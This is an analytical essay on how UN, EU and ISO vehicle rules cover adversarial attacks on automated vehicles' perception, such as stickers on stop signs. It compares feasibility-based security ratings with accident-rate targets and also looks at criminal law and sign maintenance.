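ISO standards are voluntary, but UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is binding in the countries that apply it, which include the EU's members, the United Kingdom and Japan. Manufacturers there must have an authority approve the cybersecurity of each vehicle type. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A narrow reading of this definition would exclude stickers on a road sign, because they don't threaten any component of the car.

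Other definitions are wider. A threat is any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm, and a vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. A detector that misses a sign with stickers on it has such a weakness. The regulation requires an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers every threat listed in its Annex 5 "as well as any other relevant risk". It is therefore better read as requiring manufacturers to consider altered signs, although the annex does not list them.

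| Manipulation | Closest entry in Annex 5 | Remedy listed for that entry |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite-navigation signals | Spoofing of messages, with GNSS as an example | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages |
| Laser aimed at a LiDAR | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems that have remote access |
| Magnet held near a gearbox sensor | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |
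| Altered sign, altered lane marking or projected image | None | None |

Even the listed threats have poorly matched remedies. Most civil satellite signals contain nothing that a receiver could authenticate, and controls on remote access do not stop laser light from entering a LiDAR. The entry on sensor interference may not cover LiDAR, because it appears under the vehicle's external connectivity, alongside remote keys and telematics.

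The magnet is the closest parallel to the stickers, since both give a working sensor a misleading physical input. But the annex lists the magnet under physical manipulation of the vehicle's own systems, along with swapped sensors and added hardware. An attacker needs access to the car for anything in that entry, but not to put stickers on a sign.

A vehicle cannot authenticate a road sign, because the sign carries no code to check, only an appearance that anyone can imitate or alter. Proof of origin would not help in the stop sign example either, because the sign is the genuine one the city put there and the detector fails to see it.

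A stored map of signs would be more useful. It would apply a principle from Annex 5, which suggests "correlating the data from different sources of information" to counter threats such as falsified mileage. If the map showed a stop sign that the camera did not detect, a taxi could slow down. This check would work less well against a false sign, because a sign missing from the map might be genuine but new.

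If a remedy listed in the regulation is irrelevant or insufficient for a risk the manufacturer has identified, the manufacturer must find another. But the list of threats in Annex 5 omits altered signs, which makes enforcement harder. An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has ignored a listed threat, whereas for an altered sign it first has to conclude that the risk is relevant. The authority then tests only a sample of the security measures, concentrating on risks that the manufacturer's assessment rated high, so a manufacturer that rated altered signs low, or left them out, might never have to demonstrate a defence against them.

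A UNECE footnote on the expertise assessors need cites the earlier version of ISO 21448 as an example, alongside ISO/SAE 21434. This is some indication that assessors should look beyond conventional hacking. An authority that raised the stickered sign as a concern could cite the footnote, though a manufacturer could reply that a footnote about staff skills creates no duty.

After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles for attacks, including through their logs, and report the results at least once a year. It has a "reasonable timeframe" to deal with threats that require a response. This could work well for a published attack, but less well for an unpublished one that does not show up in the logs.

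A pending proposal to amend the annex would probably leave this gap open. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed changes to the lists of threats and remedies, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), a record on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The summary covers false messages, tampering with code and data, viruses and denial of service, but does not mention altered signs, lane markings or projected images.

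In October 2026, the Netherlands presented a broader idea, an "AI management system" that would sit alongside the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as regulating how a company handles training data, validation, model changes and monitoring, without AI tests for particular products. Such a system could make a company decide which team is responsible for altered signs, but it would not by itself require the car to recognise them.

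### The automated-driving rules of June 2026

The UN forum adopted two versions of its automated-driving rules in June 2026. Under UN Regulation 185, participating countries recognise one another's approvals, while Global Technical Regulation 26 is a common text for countries to write into their own law. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells vehicle cybersecurity, describes the technical requirements as the same in both.

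A UN Regulation takes effect for every party to the 1958 agreement that has not objected or opted out (United Nations, 2026), whereas the global regulation depends on national action. The United States belongs to the agreement behind the global regulation, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the text, or to give a written reason why it cannot.

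The rules leave much of the method to manufacturers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case (the manufacturer's written safety argument) and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. A manufacturer must describe the operational design domain (ODD). According to Sidley's summary of the draft, the safety case must show how the manufacturer identified and reduced hazards and validated the system for its intended use.

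This flexibility is clearly useful for addressing attacks, because a fixed test with one published sticker would encourage manufacturers to train their systems against that sticker. Its weakness is that the safety case covers the altered sign only if the manufacturer includes it or an assessor asks about it.

The assessor can make a good argument from the required level of safety. UN News (2026) reports that automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Stickers like those in the example leave the sign legible to people, so a competent driver would stop, and a taxi that drives through has fallen short of the benchmark. The benchmark, when applied to a single junction in this way, separates attacks on machine perception from cruder vandalism, such as a bag over the sign, which could mislead a person too.

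A manufacturer could answer that the benchmark concerns overall performance. A fleet might crash far less often than human drivers and still miss one stickered sign every time. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposed clarification that calls the careful driver a "general concept". Under the proposal, manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, and no approach would be presumed better than another. Both readings therefore seem open. The choice between them matters more for attacks than for fog because attacks can concentrate failures at one place.

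According to AUTOCRYPT, the vehicle must also prevent "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries within its ODD. Researchers have published attacks using altered stop signs since 2017, so this type of attack is foreseeable even if the next pattern is not. Whether a crash was preventable is harder to settle, because no developer can rule out every pattern. But if a taxi already carried a map of stop signs, its developer would struggle to explain why the taxi never compared the map with the camera.

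AUTOCRYPT reports that the new rules treat cybersecurity as a responsibility throughout the vehicle's life and remain consistent with Regulation 155. This avoids two conflicting security regimes, but it leaves deliberately altered signs to Regulation 155, whose annex does not list them. NHTSA's list of the draft's main provisions covers the driving task, interaction with users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring, but has no separate item for deliberate interference.

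Vehicles must store safety-relevant data for monitoring, UN News reports, and in October 2026 the European Commission presented research on indicators that could help. GlobalAutoRegs describes a test on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In distinguishing crashes from normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time remaining before a collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

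Both measures are useful warnings of ordinary danger, but they would look normal when a taxi ran a hidden stop sign at an empty junction, because nothing would be ahead of it. Many taxis might run the sign before one met a lorry. An indicator based on disagreement between the map and the camera would be more likely to find the hidden sign before that happened.

The details are still changing. A guidance document will explain the requirements, including those on ODDs, safety cases and monitoring, with examples, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The UN forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the forum plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January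 2029.

Two topics on the agenda for those amendments are relevant to the altered sign. The United Kingdom has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing them. Japan wants to consider rules for end-to-end driving models, because investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident involving one. If a taxi with a separate sign detector runs a stop sign, an investigator can check whether the detector reported the sign. An end-to-end system may have no such intermediate result, which makes it harder to determine whether the stickers caused the failure and therefore which rules the system broke.

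If a car only assists its driver, however, the UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, as published by EUR-Lex, leaves the driver responsible for control at all times. The same stickers could therefore raise questions about the driver's attention in such a car, but about the manufacturer's safety case in one that drives itself.

NHTSA has begun updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists potential chapters on topics including work zones, remote assistance, safety cases and monitoring after deployment, but none specifically on cybersecurity or deliberate interference.

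### European rules on automated vehicles and AI

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 requires documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks "in the relevant scenarios" and throughout its lifetime. It sets parameters for traffic scenarios, criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept and tests, and requirements for reporting data from vehicles in use. As under ISO 21448, the assessment covers the stickered sign only if someone includes it among the scenarios.

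The regulation also gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour). A manufacturer can compare that figure with accident data and estimates of ordinary failures, but to compare the risk from attacks it must first assume how often they will occur.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to naming the problem. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model err. A computed pattern on a stop sign is a clear example.

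But Article 15 does not apply directly to the taxi. The Act places vehicles in a group of products that already have their own approval laws, and exempts them from most of its requirements. Instead, it amends those laws so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future rules on AI safety components. Article 15 could therefore shape a later vehicle regulation, but an approval authority cannot refuse to approve the taxi today for failing to meet the article's requirements.

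The Act uses the same indirect method for aviation, where EASA has been developing guidance on machine learning. That guidance requires a developer to define the operating domain, show that the training and test data cover it, and check that inputs in service stay inside it. It also includes an assessment of security risks specific to machine learning, so one document covers both domain assurance and security. However, the check on inputs would help little against an attacker's pattern that lies inside the domain. EASA concentrates on systems that assist or work with people, so it offers no ready-made approval for a pilotless airliner. Its advice on false satellite signals is separate and applies mainly to conventional receivers.

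### Feasibility in place of probability

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the developer would analyse the sign with a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The analyst first identifies what needs protection, here the correctness of the detector's output, and rates the potential damage, a collision at the junction, as severe. The analyst then describes how someone could cause the collision, rates how feasible that is, and combines the severity and feasibility ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. The developer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

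One method in the standard rates the feasibility of an attack by adding points for the time, expertise, product knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attacker needs. No step in the standard requires the probability of an attack. In the method's example scale, a total of 13 or less means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low. The table applies that scale, using illustrative levels for each attacker, to stickers on a stop sign and to the deformed traffic cone that neither a camera nor a LiDAR detected.

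| What the attacker needs | Stickers, new design | Cone, new design | Cone, finished copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Layperson: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
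| Total | 11 | 35 | 1 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | High |

For a severe impact, the standard's example matrix gives a risk value of 2 when feasibility is very low and 5 when it is high. The cone's risk value would therefore rise from 2 to 5 as soon as someone offered finished copies, before the cone had caused any accidents that could affect an accident rate. The main advantage of using feasibility is that a developer can rate an attack that nobody has carried out, without predicting how attackers will change their behaviour.

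However, the rating depends on the method. The standard also allows a simpler method that rates attacks by the access they need, from high feasibility for attacks over a network to very low for those that need physical access. Stickers on a sign don't fit this scale well, because the attacker neither connects to the car nor touches it. An analyst who classed them as physical would rate their feasibility very low, even though the same attack scored high in the table.

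The developer also cannot add a security risk value of 5 to an accident rate. Security risk values are rankings, so a risk of 4 is not twice a risk of 2. ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, while Regulation 155 defines it as the potential for a threat to exploit a vulnerability and cause harm. A team that found a safety risk of one death in 20 million hours and a security risk of 3 could not tell whether the total met the EU's indicative target.

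Feasibility also leaves out motive and scale. Covering a sign with a bag needs no expertise and would score close to zero, although few people may want to do it. Stickers would receive the same score at a quiet junction as at one that a thousand taxis pass each day, if they were equally easy to place. A developer who used the ratings alone could spend too much defending against easy attacks that nobody tries, or too little on a difficult one that would affect a whole fleet.

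### Joining the two analyses

One proposal is to start from the dangerous action instead of its cause. A 2018 paper by Sabaliauskaite, Liew and Cui, listed in ISO 21448's bibliography, combines safety and security analysis using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst lists dangerous control actions, such as not braking for a stop sign, and then looks for every way each one could arise.

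For the taxi, the list would include leaves in front of the sign, glare, a shopkeeper's advertisement, computed stickers and an intruder who deletes the sign from the stored map. Because the analysis lists all the causes before sorting them by intention, the stickers can no longer be left out of both standards. The analysis also shows which defences cover several causes. Comparing the camera with the map would help with the first four, but not if an intruder had altered the map and someone else the sign.

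BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* also moves in this direction. It gives guidance on design, testing and monitoring for highly automated vehicles, and outlines cybersecurity considerations. A shared document or list still does not determine how much risk is acceptable. The developer has to find some way to compare hazards such as leaves, which are measured by how often they occur, with attacks such as stickers, which are scored by feasibility.

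A quantitative assessment could begin with the harm from one attempt, which does not depend on how many attempts there will be. If an altered sign stays up for T days, n vulnerable cars pass it each day, a share s of them miss it, and a share h of those misses cause a death, then

expected deaths per attempt = T × n × s × h

Suppose the sign stays up for three days, 200 taxis pass it each day, 30 per cent miss it, and one miss in 10,000 causes a death. Each attempt would then cause an expected 0.018 deaths (3 × 200 × 0.3 × 0.0001). If the fleet drives ten million hours a year, the EU's indicative target allows one death a year. A developer who reserved a tenth of that allowance for altered signs could tolerate about 5.6 attempts a year.

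This means the developer has to judge only whether there could be more than five or six attempts, rather than determine their exact rate, which is impossible. It also lets the developer compare defences. Repairing the sign within six hours instead of three days would raise the tolerable number to about 67 attempts. If a more effective pattern made every taxi miss the sign, the tolerable number would fall to about 1.7 with the three-day repair.

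A fleet operator can count how many of its taxis pass a junction, and tests on a closed track can give a rough value for s. The share of misses that cause a death is harder to measure, and an attacker could raise it by choosing a junction where drivers cannot see crossing traffic. The developer should therefore calculate the result for the worst junctions as well as the average one. Deaths from collisions would be the wrong measure for attacks meant to trap a passenger or block an ambulance.

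### The person with the stickers and the owner of the sign

Vehicle rules apply to the manufacturer, while criminal law applies to the person who altered the sign. In England and Wales, for example, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to interfere with traffic equipment intentionally and without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. A person can commit the offence without causing a crash or accessing a vehicle's software.

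The last condition, that the danger be obvious, is harder to apply when people can still read the sign, since most would not expect a few stickers to endanger anyone. But the court must also take account of what the accused knew. Someone who had computed the pattern to defeat a taxi's detector could hardly argue that the danger was not obvious, though a teenager who copied it from a video might have a better defence.

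Other manipulations may fall outside laws on traffic signs. A stop sign on a shirt or in an advertisement leaves official signs intact, and the cones that trapped taxis in Denver led to no charges because prosecutors found no damage. Criminal law can deter people who expect to be caught, which may reduce the number of attempts, but it cannot be used in a safety case as evidence that a particular taxi will stop.

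The authority that maintains the road can remove the stickers, and the calculation above suggests how valuable a quick repair could be. But road inspectors normally check whether people can see and read a sign, so one with a few small stickers may pass. The first evidence of a problem may come from the taxi fleet, if its cameras and map repeatedly disagree at one junction. Under the reporting duties described above, the manufacturer reports to the approval authorities. A direct report to whoever maintains the sign would get it repaired sooner, which would also protect other companies' cars with the same weakness.
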